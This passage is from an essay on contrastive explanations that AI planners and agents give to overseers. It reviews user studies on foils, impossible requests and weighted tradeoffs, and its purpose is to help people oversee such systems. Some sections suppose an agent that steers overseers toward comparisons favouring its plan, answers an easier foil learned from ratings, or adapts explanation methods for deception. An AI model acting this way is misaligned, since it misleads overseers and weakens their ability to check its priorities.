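The best plan takes 20 minutes. Tom goes ahead, sets up shelf 6 and then shelf 1, and moves on to shelf 2. Jerry follows with the first pallet, unloads it at shelf 6, picks up the second pallet there and takes it to shelf 1.

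### From a question to a second plan

Early in this plan, Tom is standing at shelf 6 beside the second pallet but leaves without it. A user who finds this odd can ask about it, and the system answers in four stages:

1. The user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet at shelf 6.
2. The system translates the question into a constraint: at some point, Tom must load the second pallet at shelf 6.
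3. It writes the constraint into the planning problem. It gives the planner a new version of the loading action, which also records that the action has happened, and adds Tom's loading of this pallet to the list of goals.
4. The planner solves the altered problem. The system checks the new plan against the original model and displays it next to the old one, using colours to mark actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

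The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom sets up both shelves as before, then goes back to shelf 6 for the second pallet and takes it to shelf 1. Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 with the first pallet until Tom is out of the way. The user learns that having Tom carry the pallet would add 3.5 minutes, at least in the version the planner found. They can accept the original plan, or add another constraint and run the planner again.

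This shows that the foil was available, at least according to the planner's model. It does not show how the planner arrived at the original plan, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot answer questions about the planning process. The planner may not have considered giving the pallet to Tom until someone asked. If so, the 3.5 minutes justify the plan, in the sense used in Miller's survey, but do not explain how the planner chose it.

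### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions such a system should handle, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three animated plans: a family crossing a river, a delivery of six packages by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants, none of whom worked in planning, watched each video until they had no more questions, and wrote down 168 questions in total.

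| What the person asked | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave this action out? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before (or after) that one? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now rather than some time earlier or later? | 6 |
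| Why does this action not happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Other questions | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues classify 151 of the questions (90%), all but the last group, as contrastive and local. A local question concerns a particular decision rather than how the planner works in general. They told people to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan for the second and third videos, but this probably made little difference to the form of the questions, because 65 of the 67 questions for the first video, which had no such instruction, were also why-questions.

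The 90% depends more on how one counts. In 92 of the 168 questions, the foil is only that the planner should have left out or added an action. Krarup and colleagues count "Why did it do that?" as contrastive because they read it as "Why did it do that rather than not do it?", which philosophers such as Temple would not regard as a real contrast. Only 35 questions, about one in five, named a rival action. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

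A question with such a thin foil can still get a useful answer. Tom has no work left after setting up shelf 1, so the user might ask why the plan then moves him to shelf 2. To answer, the planner has to plan without that move, and it returns the same 23.5-minute plan as before. Without the move, Tom would be blocking shelf 1 when Jerry arrived with the second pallet.

### What the overseer gains, and what the planner still decides

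When the overseer names the foil, the agent cannot limit the comparison to alternatives that make its plan look good, and the foil may even be better than the plan. The delivery robot's template always ends by rejecting the alternative, because the robot assumes it has already found the best route. Planners for larger problems often stop when they run out of time, so their plans may be far from the best.

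Krarup and colleagues tested their system with randomly generated questions about standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the constraints these questions imposed led to better plans. In one problem, which involved moving and stacking crates with trucks and hoists, a constraint shortened the plan from about 256 time units to 171. An overseer who asks about a foil and gets a better plan has found a fault in the agent's search, whatever the agent's priorities are.

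However, a constraint fixes only part of a plan, and the planner fills in the rest. Suppose the user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, which neither pallet needs. The planner adds a detour in which Tom sets up the shelf but nobody uses it, and the plan takes 23 minutes. Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, under which setting up shelf 4 had to contribute to a goal. The resulting plan takes 29 minutes, because Tom puts the first pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries it to shelf 6. Neither plan would satisfy someone who wanted shelf 4 ready for tomorrow's delivery.

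Small differences in the wording of a question can greatly change the result. The question about Tom and the second pallet led to a plan that took 3.5 minutes longer. If the user instead asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 when he arrives there rather than loading the pallet at that moment, the system keeps the plan up to that point, makes the substitution and replans the rest. It then finds that the task is impossible, because both robots are carrying pallets, neither shelf is ready, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf.

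The planner also uses its own weights to fill in the rest of the plan, which matters most when an overseer wants to test those weights. Suppose the delivery robot's weights make a collision equal to 15 minutes of travel, while its overseer thinks a collision is as bad as an hour's delay. On a new delivery, the overseer asks why the robot did not use the east corridor.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Score at 15 minutes a collision | Score at 60 minutes a collision |
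|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 15 | 0.4 | 21 | 39 |
| East corridor at full speed | 14 | 0.6 | 23 | 50 |
| East corridor at half speed | 22 | 0.2 | 25 | 34 |

The robot looks for the lowest score among routes through the east corridor and returns the full-speed version. This route saves one minute but adds 0.2 expected collisions, and the overseer agrees that it is worse than the robot's plan. By the overseer's standards, however, driving through the corridor at half speed would have been the best of the three. Although the overseer chose the foil, the robot used its own weights to pick which version to show, and this hid their disagreement about the half-speed route.

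Even without a disagreement about weights, the comparison may be unfair if the planner misses the best version of the foil. If the planner finds a version of B that takes 23.5 minutes, the best version takes at most 23.5 minutes, so an incomplete search can make the foil look worse than it is but never better.

The overseer can address both problems by adding constraints, such as requiring half speed in the corridor. Krarup and colleagues point out that a long enough series of constraints can single out any valid plan. In their tests, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes after 12 rounds of added constraints. Thinking of the right constraint is harder. The overseer in the example would have to suspect that speed was the issue. An overseer who already knew exactly which plan they wanted could just compare it with the robot's.

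### Did the comparison help?

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to explore the 20-minute warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between plans highlighted, along with their costs. The other ten saw the new plan next to the original without highlighting. All of them could ask as many questions as they liked. The volunteers with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average, and those without it asked 3.7.

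Afterwards the participants rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without, a difference that Krarup and colleagues report as highly significant. But their p-value, about one in ten million, is so small for 20 people that they seem to have treated each person's several answers as independent. The ratings also measure only satisfaction. The warehouse plan was already the best one available, so the study could not show whether the comparison would help anyone catch a bad plan. Sukkerd and colleagues tested that with the delivery robot.

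Participants who had highlighting still wanted more from the explanations. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The display shows that Jerry reaches shelf 6 later in the new plan, but users have to work out that Tom was in the way. Miller found the same weakness in systems that put two complete explanations side by side, where the user has to find the difference that Lipton's condition requires.

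### When the foil is impossible

Sometimes there is no second plan to show. Jerry cannot deliver the second pallet between the 11th and 13th minutes, so a user who insists on it gets no plan. Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of such failures to future work. They also show that a missing plan does not prove the foil is impossible. In one experiment they generated 840 constrained problems, replacing any they could prove unsolvable, and the planner still failed to solve 86 of them in the time allowed.

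Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain impossible requests by identifying the goals that conflict. In their example, a parent would like to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so the parent can't do all three. Two definitions describe the problem and the ways out of it:

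- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for any smaller selection from the set. Here there is one, consisting of dinner and the match.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the parent could give up to make the rest achievable, with no goal in it given up unnecessarily. Here there are two, one containing only dinner and the other only the match.

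Every correction set must include at least one goal from each conflict. If dinner also clashed with shopping, the parent could give up dinner, which would resolve both conflicts, or keep dinner and give up the match and the shopping.

If the plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system can reply that they would have to cancel the match. An earlier system, described in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), gave answers of the same form for a delivery problem with two trucks and limited fuel. If a user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the system answers that two of the packages could then no longer travel in the same truck.

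Such an answer covers every possible plan, rather than one example as in Krarup and colleagues' system, so the planner can't choose an unfavourable version of the foil. But every goal has to be something that a plan either achieves or doesn't, so the answer can't include the fact that a foil would take 3.5 minutes longer.

### A conflict says nothing about ranking

Suppose an agent plans the shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it did not plan dinner as well. The agent truthfully answers that dinner and the match conflict. That conflict does not depend on the agent's priorities, so an agent that values the match far more than dinner could give this answer, and so could one that values them equally and kept the match because it came first on the list.

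Miller accepts that infeasibility is the right answer to such a question, but an overseer who asks nothing further learns nothing about the tradeoff. For example, an agent that always drops the same goal when time is short can truthfully say each time that it could not do everything.

To learn how the agent ranks its goals, the parent has to replace the impossible foil with a possible one. The parent can use the correction sets to find it. The agent's plan gives up dinner and keeps shopping and the match, while giving up the match instead would leave shopping and dinner. The parent can therefore ask, "Why shopping and the match rather than shopping and dinner?" If the agent chooses the plan whose goals have the highest total value, its choice shows that it values the match at least as much as dinner. In Fouilhé and colleagues' example, the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1,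 so the agent's plan scores 4 and the alternative scores 3.

The parent has to be careful with this inference when there are several conflicts. If dinner also clashes with shopping, the agent must choose between dinner alone and the other two goals together. An agent that skips dinner has shown only that it values dinner no more than the match and the shopping combined. It might value dinner at 3.5 points and the match at 3, and still skip dinner.

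Some foils are impossible in any circumstances, such as being in two places at once, but others are impossible only because of a limit someone set. The trucks in Eifler and Hoffmann's example run short because each starts with only three units of fuel, and with more fuel some of the conflicts would presumably disappear. Whoever set that limit has already decided how far to trade fuel against deliveries, and the planner treats that decision as fixed. An overseer who accepts "impossible" as an answer may therefore be overlooking the most important tradeoff in the plan.

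### Can people use explanations of conflicts?

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried their explanations on six planning researchers who already knew the approach. Each had up to ten attempts to find a set of goals with a high total value. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points out of a possible 14, after an average of about six attempts. Those who could not ask questions averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 without one person who gave up early. Six experts are too few to establish much. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite a later study by Eifler and others (2022), which found that explaining conflicts was more effective than giving no explanation.

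Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the explanations. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 possible activities, 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Each activity was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Of these participants, 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The other 66 could type questions in their own words to a language model, which passed them to the same explanation program and put the results into ordinary language.

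People with the language model averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and people with the templates averaged 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But the language model group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. With the language model, but not with the templates, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher. The answers may have helped them, or keener participants may have both asked more and tried harder.

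Neither the language model nor the planner had the activities' point values. They could show which activities conflicted and what people might give up, but not which of the 313 correction sets to choose. The study thus shows that a system can answer questions about impossible foils without having a ranking of the alternatives.

The language model could introduce errors when it interpreted participants' questions and when it summarized the conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to an answer that skipped the explanation program. The researchers did not measure whether the summaries were accurate, which an overseer would need to know, especially since people found the summaries helpful.

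In an earlier pilot, members of the public often struggled to think of questions, and the ones they did ask covered a narrow range. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest up to three questions at each step. In the main study, people picked 62% of their questions from these suggestions.

Suggesting foils makes the system easier to use, but it partly undoes the advantage of letting the overseer choose one. If the agent under examination wrote the suggestions, it could steer overseers towards comparisons that favoured it while they felt they had chosen the questions themselves. It would be safer to have someone other than the agent's developer write them. A separate problem is how the system should interpret a bare "why?" from an overseer who has no foil in mind.

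### When only part of the foil is possible

An overseer's foil may contain several requests, only some of which can be met together. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) describe a planning assistant for this situation in *RADAR-X*. In their example, a fire chief is responding to a small fire. The system's plan sends small fire engines and has the chief address the media. The chief also wants to send big engines and post on social media, and proposes a foil with all four actions.

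According to the system's model, the chief can't deploy both kinds of engine. The chief also can't address the media separately after posting on social media, because journalists will already have picked up the news from the post. To explain why the foil fails, the system looks for the smallest correction to the chief's beliefs that rules it out. It mentions only the conflict between the social media post and the media address. That conflict is enough to reject the foil, but if the chief responded by dropping the post, the foil would still fail because of the engines.

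To find this correction, the system needs a model of what the chief believes, which Valmeekam and colleagues assume it already has. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that such techniques can also be adapted for lying and deception. A program that can calculate which true statement would make someone abandon an alternative could look for a false one in much the same way.

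After explaining the failure, the system offers three ways to continue. It can return the closest plan, which keeps as many of the requested actions as possible. It can show the chief each conflict, here between two kinds of engine and between two ways of informing the public, and ask which action to drop. Or it can list the largest combinations of requested actions that would work. There are four of these, because the two conflicts are independent and the chief can choose either action in each.

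The closest plan requires the least effort from the chief but gives the system the most discretion. All four combinations keep two of the requested actions, so they are equally close to the foil. In the example, the system keeps the small engines and the media address, which were already in its own plan, so the chief gets the original choices back. Valmeekam and colleagues recognise that the closest plan may keep the actions the user values least, and offer the conflicts and combinations partly for this reason.

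The list of combinations is the most useful of the three for someone testing the agent, because each combination is a foil that the agent could have chosen. The chief can ask why the agent sent small engines rather than big ones while holding the media address fixed, and then ask about the media address separately. But the list can get long, and the system has to search through subsets of the foil, whose number doubles with every action added. The search took about 30 seconds for the four actions in the example.

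Valmeekam and colleagues also examined whether people want to raise a foil at all. They gave 35 students a delivery problem and let them choose a plan, then suggested a different plan that looked invalid because the students lacked some relevant facts. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested its plan rather than any other. The students may have raised foils less often than people responsible for the outcome would, because they had no stake in the deliveries and because people tend to ask about a plan that looks invalid.

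## Why-questions that leave the alternative unstated

In a story that is probably apocryphal, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed rather than earning an honest living. Alan Garfinkel used the story to argue that a question like the priest's has no definite answer until someone supplies a foil. Sutton's answer was true, and another robber might have found it a perfectly good explanation.

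The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Its main route takes 15 minutes and has 0.4 expected collisions. Suppose it treats one collision as being as bad as 30 minutes of travel, and an overseer asks, "Why did you take the main route?" The overseer could have at least three alternatives in mind, and the robot has a different true answer for each.

| Foil | True answer | What the answer shows about the weights |
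|---|---|---|
| The short cut (10 minutes, 0.8 collisions) | It would save 5 minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions | A collision counts for at least 12.5 minutes |
| The detour (25 minutes, 0.2 collisions) | It would avoid 0.2 expected collisions but add 10 minutes | A collision counts for at most 50 minutes |
| Waiting until evening, when the corridors are empty | The package was due by noon | Nothing, if someone else set the deadline |

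Someone who hears the main route compared only with the short cut will think the robot is careful, while someone who hears it compared only with the detour will think it is hurried. Suppose an overseer who would have preferred the detour asks why the robot chose the main route, without naming an alternative. If the robot compares it with the short cut, it will reply that the main route has fewer collisions. The overseer cares about collisions and may well be satisfied, even though they disagree with the robot about the detour. The priest could tell that Sutton had misunderstood him, but the overseer may not notice that the robot has answered a different question.

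The choice of foil also affects how hard the question is. Someone answering "Why P rather than Q?" can take for granted that one of the two would happen. Gijsbers shows that making the foil more specific never makes a question harder. "Why not the short cut?" is therefore no harder than "Why not some other route?", which also requires a reason for rejecting the detour. A bare "why?", read as "why this rather than not this?", is the hardest version because the answerer can take nothing for granted. An agent that supplies the foil itself can make the question easier by choosing a narrow one.

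### How people work out what the asker meant

Miller, reviewing the psychology, notes that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them, and that the foil is what they expected instead. When the foil is unstated, the answerer therefore has to guess what the asker expected. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people do this in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, and showed all 15 versions to 200 people in the United States. In one version, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than an open window, but Sally opens the window.

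Besch and Gerstenberg divided the participants into four groups of about 50, and each group answered a different question by choosing from three options:

- One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the contrast that the asker had in mind.
- Another did not learn what Sally did, and chose what could happen next.
- Another learned what she did and chose the alternative closest to it.
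- The last group also learned what she did, and chose what could have happened instead.

The share of people who picked an alternative as the foil correlated most strongly with the share who thought it could have happened instead (r = 0.82), and less strongly with closeness (0.62) and with what people expected beforehand (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the event itself changes which alternatives seem likely. A reader might expect Frank to act before anything happens, but once Sally has opened the window, it seems more natural to ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

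The two kinds of expectation are hard to separate because they correlated at 0.86. Participants were also told to assume that the asker knew the same facts as they did. But an overseer often asks "why?" because they know something the agent doesn't, or because the agent knows something they don't. An agent that judged the overseer's expectations by its own information could easily pick the wrong foil.

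Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same task to four language models, running each one 50 times on every scenario. The model's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 cases for Llama 3.1 70B and in 10 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, matched in 6 and 5. Guessing among the three options would match in 5 cases on average.

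Matching the most common choice is also a lenient test, because people often disagreed about what the asker meant. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore compared each model's whole distribution of answers with the human one, using cross-entropy, where lower is better. Comparing one half of the participants with the other half gave a score of 0.86, while Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. A program that picked a foil at random would have scored 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), better than all four models. The models probably did worse because they kept giving the same answer where people were divided. An agent with that habit would not notice when it should ask what the overseer meant.

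Besch and Gerstenberg also raise the concern, which they have not yet tested, that explainers may prefer foils for which they can give a coherent explanation, and so interpret questions as ones they can answer well. Explainers need not be dishonest to do this. To someone worried about collisions, the robot's refusal of the short cut is easier to defend than its refusal of the detour. An agent trained on people's ratings of its explanations might learn to address the easier foil.

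### Listing the alternatives the agent had

One way to avoid guessing is to work out every foil the question could sensibly have. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for belief-desire-intention agents, which pursue goals by choosing among plans that a programmer wrote in advance. These plans form a goal tree. At some branches the agent must complete every step, and at others it chooses one option.

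In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. It can take a staff card, either its own or a colleague's, to the kitchen, where the coffee is free but poor. It can make decent free coffee in the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there. Or it can buy good but expensive coffee at a shop. Ann is out, but the agent has money and both cards are available. The agent picks up its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee.

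If someone asks why the agent took its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
6. It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer includes only two factors, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. The other four factors concern the choice of the kitchen, where either card would have worked. Winikoff also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive answer was about the same length no matter how long the full explanation was.

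When the person does not state a foil, the method first finds all the valid ones. Intuitively, a valid foil is an action the agent could have taken instead of the fact but did not. Checking this directly would mean exploring many possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff uses a simpler condition. The fact and the foil must each be a possible first step of an option at the same choice in the tree. If the fact is that the agent took its own card, then taking a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop are all valid foils. Paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to walk there first.

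By the same condition, walking to the kitchen has no valid foils, because the agent had already settled on the kitchen when it took the card. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the earliest action that surprised them. An overseer who first noticed the agent on its way to the kitchen would have to know to ask about taking the card instead.

The method then finds the answer for each valid foil and combines them, keeping every factor that appears in at least one answer. In the coffee example, this brings back all six factors, because the answer for the foil of walking to the shop contains them all. One of them is Ann's absence, which explains why the agent did not get coffee in her office but not why it did not go to the shop. Lipton's difference condition would exclude that factor, but Winikoff's method includes it because the method reports every option that was unavailable at the choice,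 even those the question was not about.

An overseer interested in tradeoffs also can't learn from the answer how cheap the shop's coffee would have to be for the agent to choose it. The answer shows only that the agent ranks free, poor coffee above expensive, good coffee. Winikoff notes that a designer can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would make the reasons more precise.

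The list of valid foils also contains only what the programmer put in the tree. If Sutton's tree had "rob something" at the top, the method would list robbing shops or trains as foils for robbing banks, but not earning money legally.

### When a full explanation was worse than none

Winikoff tested the explanations by showing people three scenarios for each of two imaginary systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Winikoff excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 respondents.

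People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people given full explanations. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people given no explanation did. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

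Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so lower confidence counts as a bad result. An overseer would want explanations to lower confidence in a system that had made a mistake, but the study did not test that. It suggests that answering every possible foil at once has a drawback, since the joined answers can be as long as full ones.

The system can also pick a foil that nobody has in mind. In one scenario, the pancake robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. The unstated foil is tossing the pancake in the air. Participants preferred the full explanation, which also mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks they may not have considered tossing a likely alternative, and might have been wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

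Participants also preferred the full explanation in a scenario with a real tradeoff. A drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low, and it flies towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not there yet. The obvious question is why it went to charge instead of guiding the rescue worker, and the full explanation at least mentioned the low battery. Stating a foil in the answer shortened the explanation but shifted its focus away from the tradeoff.

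### Predicting the person's foil

The pancake robot and the drone used foils from their goal trees without considering what the person expected. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to predict the expectation instead. Their program explains the behaviour of a smart building that follows rules such as "if the meeting room is occupied, turn the status light orange". When the light does something unexpected, the program scores the other rules on four factors:

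- how many conditions the rule shares with the one that acted
- whether the person asking wrote the rule
- how often the rule has acted
- how often the program has explained it before

It gives the factors equal weight and takes the rule with the best overall score as the foil. In one test, Alice sees people leaving a meeting and wonders why the light is still orange. The program infers that she expected green, the colour her rule sets for an empty room. In another, Bob has written a rule that turns the lights blue if rain is expected at lunchtime. He sees the same orange light on a rainy day, and the program infers that he expected blue.

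The foils are different, but the program gives Alice and Bob the same reason, that the sensors showed the room was occupied. This is a good answer for Alice, because the light would have turned green if the room had been empty. But if rain was forecast, the conditions for Bob's rule held too, and he would still not know why the meeting rule prevailed over his. Herbold and colleagues' program can identify the right foil and still fail to explain why one rule took priority over another. They tried it on only four test cases and did not test it on users. In the example they work through, the figures for how often rules had acted are made up.

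Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of predicted foils in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends Pilates. Participants also read that many people would choose resistance training, and that it may build more muscle but does less for flexibility than Pilates.

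To predict what people would choose, Buçinca and colleagues asked 20 people to make five choices each without help. They fitted one set of weights for intensity, goals and preferences to those choices, and another to the choices of an exercise expert. The foil was the exercise, other than the AI's recommendation, that scored highest under the 20 people's weights. The program then used the expert's weights to find where the two exercises differed, and a language model put the differences into words.

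The model of human choices was only moderately accurate, correctly predicting which of two exercises people would favour in 69% of cases. But its foils matched those of the usual method, which compares the AI's recommendation with the AI's own second choice, only about 63% of the time. A program that always used its second choice as the foil would often miss the alternative a person was likely to have in mind.

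Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 628 participants. Each person answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, then another five alone. The table gives the share of correct answers to the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the middle 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with reasons for it only | 39% |
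| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own stated choice | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw only reasons for the recommendation. Their advantage over people who saw a random foil was less certain (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise suited the fictional person to some extent. They did not differ significantly in learning from people whose own choice was the foil. That group also received some one-sided explanations, because there was nothing to contrast when someone's choice matched the recommendation.

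These results concern learning, whereas an overseer is testing the agent's priorities. The system was meant to move participants' choices closer to the expert's, and they scored higher because it did. An overseer needs to keep their own standards while examining the agent's. If they adopt the agent's weights because of the comparison, they will stop noticing the disagreement.

Contrast did not help people resist bad advice, either. Even a foil that matches what people would have chosen can make a poor decision look good. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and participants followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either a predicted foil or a one-sided explanation, and 59% of the time when they had first committed to their own choice. On those questions the AI recommended the mistake that people were most likely to make and compared it with their next most likely mistake.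 Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why seeing a second option did not help, since the recommendation was the better of two wrong answers.

### Choosing a remedy

The most reliable remedy is for the overseer to state the foil, which both Besch and Gerstenberg and Winikoff recommend. A planner like the one Krarup and colleagues built can then turn the foil into a constraint. Stating a foil doesn't help if the agent does not rank it against the fact, and some overseers have no foil in mind. Stating one can also be less pleasant. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who gave their own choice before the AI criticised it felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil. That matters for a consumer product, but an overseer can reasonably accept it. An overseer who writes down the expected choice before reading the agent's explanation also has a record of their own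 priorities that the explanation can't influence.

If the overseer asks only "why?", the agent could ask which alternative they have in mind. The extra step is worthwhile when the likely foils have different answers, as the short cut, the detour and waiting until evening do, but not when one reason would cover them all. If the agent offers a list of options, it can steer the overseer just as suggested questions can, but including "something else" at least lets the overseer add a foil.

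Answering several foils works particularly well for tradeoffs, provided the agent keeps the answers separate. The robot's refusal of the short cut sets a lower limit on the weight it gives to a collision, and its refusal of the detour sets an upper limit. An overseer would learn more from two foils that differ from the plan in opposite directions than from a long list of similar ones. If the robot joined the reasons as Winikoff's method joins factors, it would say that it took the main route because it was safer and because it was faster. Each reason is true for one of the foils, but no single alternative was both slower and more dangerous.

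Predicting the foil requires the least effort from the overseer, and it makes sense where an agent handles too many routine questions to ask about each one. The agent should then say which foil it has assumed, so that the overseer can correct a wrong guess. Herbold and colleagues' program does this by mentioning the colour it predicts the person expected. The pancake robot did not state its foil. People read that it had used a spatula because it had one, but they could not have known that the alternative was to toss the pancake.

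## A compromise plan that no set of weights would choose

The delivery robot's two refusals set a lower and an upper limit on the weight it gave to a collision, and any weight between those limits is consistent with both refusals. With some plans, the lower limit is higher than the upper one, so no single set of weights could have produced both of the agent's answers, even though each makes sense alone.

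*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but is less rich. Suppose an agent makes the choice, the minerals are copper and zinc, and the sites yield these amounts in tonnes a day:

| Plan | Copper | Zinc |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

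More is better on both objectives. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another loses some copper or some zinc. The agent chooses B.

Let w be the weight on copper and 1 − w the weight on zinc. Plan A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4 whatever the weight. If the owner asks "Why B rather than A?", the agent can reply that 4 tonnes of zinc are worth more than 6 extra tonnes of copper, which is true only if w is below 0.4. If the owner asks "Why B rather than C?", the agent can reply that 4 tonnes of copper are worth more than 6 extra tonnes of zinc, which is true only if w is above 0.6. No weight makes both answers true. A and C both score 5 at w = 0.5, and one of them scores more than 5 at any other weight, so B never has the highest score.

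An owner who asked about only one of the other plans would not notice the conflict. Overseers should therefore ask about several foils and check whether any one set of weights fits all the answers. Finding a conflict can take more foils when there are more objectives. Suppose three sites each yield 10 tonnes of a different mineral, and a mixed site yields 3 tonnes of each. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that prefers the mixed site to a single-mineral site must give that mineral a weight of at most 0.3. Any two of these limits are compatible, because the remaining mineral can have a weight of 0.4, but all three are not, because the weights would add up to at most 0.9.

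When the limits cross, the owner knows that the agent did not pick the plan with the highest weighted sum of tonnages. The choice may still be good. The survey's owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. The agent may also have an objective the owner doesn't know about, or it may value each extra tonne less than the one before. If it adds the square roots of the two tonnages, for example, B scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the other plans score about 3.16. But the agent may instead have the yields wrong, or it may have learned its task badly, as the HalfCheetah imitator did.

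### Which plans weighted sums miss

The plans can be plotted as points on a graph, with copper on one axis and zinc on the other. A set of weights fixes the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means moving that line as far outwards as it can go while still touching a plan. That plan can be A or C but never B, because B lies inside the straight line joining them.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. But when policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies maximise no weighted sum, though weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if random choice is allowed.

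If the agent can choose at random, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, because tossing a coin between A and C gives an expected 5 tonnes of each mineral, which is more than B yields of either. Moving the equipment back and forth between A and C would give the same average without relying on chance. The owner might therefore ask, "Why B rather than alternating between A and C?" If the equipment is easy to move, B is hard to defend under any rule that always prefers more of both minerals.

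There can be good reasons not to mix plans. Moving the equipment may be expensive, or clients may need both minerals every day. An expected 5 tonnes of zinc is of little use to a client who receives none because of a coin toss. The survey similarly says that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin.

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine objectives in planning problems like these. An overseer could easily assume that an agent uses a weighted sum and, after a single foil, infer a weight that the agent does not have.

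### Minimums and strict priorities

Suppose the company requires at least 3 tonnes of each mineral and wants the highest total among the plans that qualify. Only B qualifies. The agent can explain that it chose B rather than A because A yields no zinc, and the company requires at least 3 tonnes. This satisfies Lipton's difference condition, since B meets the minimum and A does not. The explanation doesn't include a rate of exchange between the minerals, and the agent would mislead the owner if it added that the zinc was worth more than the copper.

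The owner can test a minimum by asking about a plan that falls just short of it. If A yielded 2.9 tonnes of zinc as well as its 10 tonnes of copper, the agent would still reject it, giving up 6 tonnes of copper for 1.1 tonnes of zinc. At 3 tonnes of zinc, the agent would switch to A. An owner who finds this jump unreasonable should question the minimum with whoever set it.

Under a strict priority, also called a lexicographic order, the agent compares plans on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. An agent that gives copper strict priority chooses A, and one that gives zinc strict priority chooses C. But an agent that needs at least 3 tonnes of zinc, and then as much copper as possible, chooses B. It rejects A because A has too little zinc, and C because C has less copper than B.

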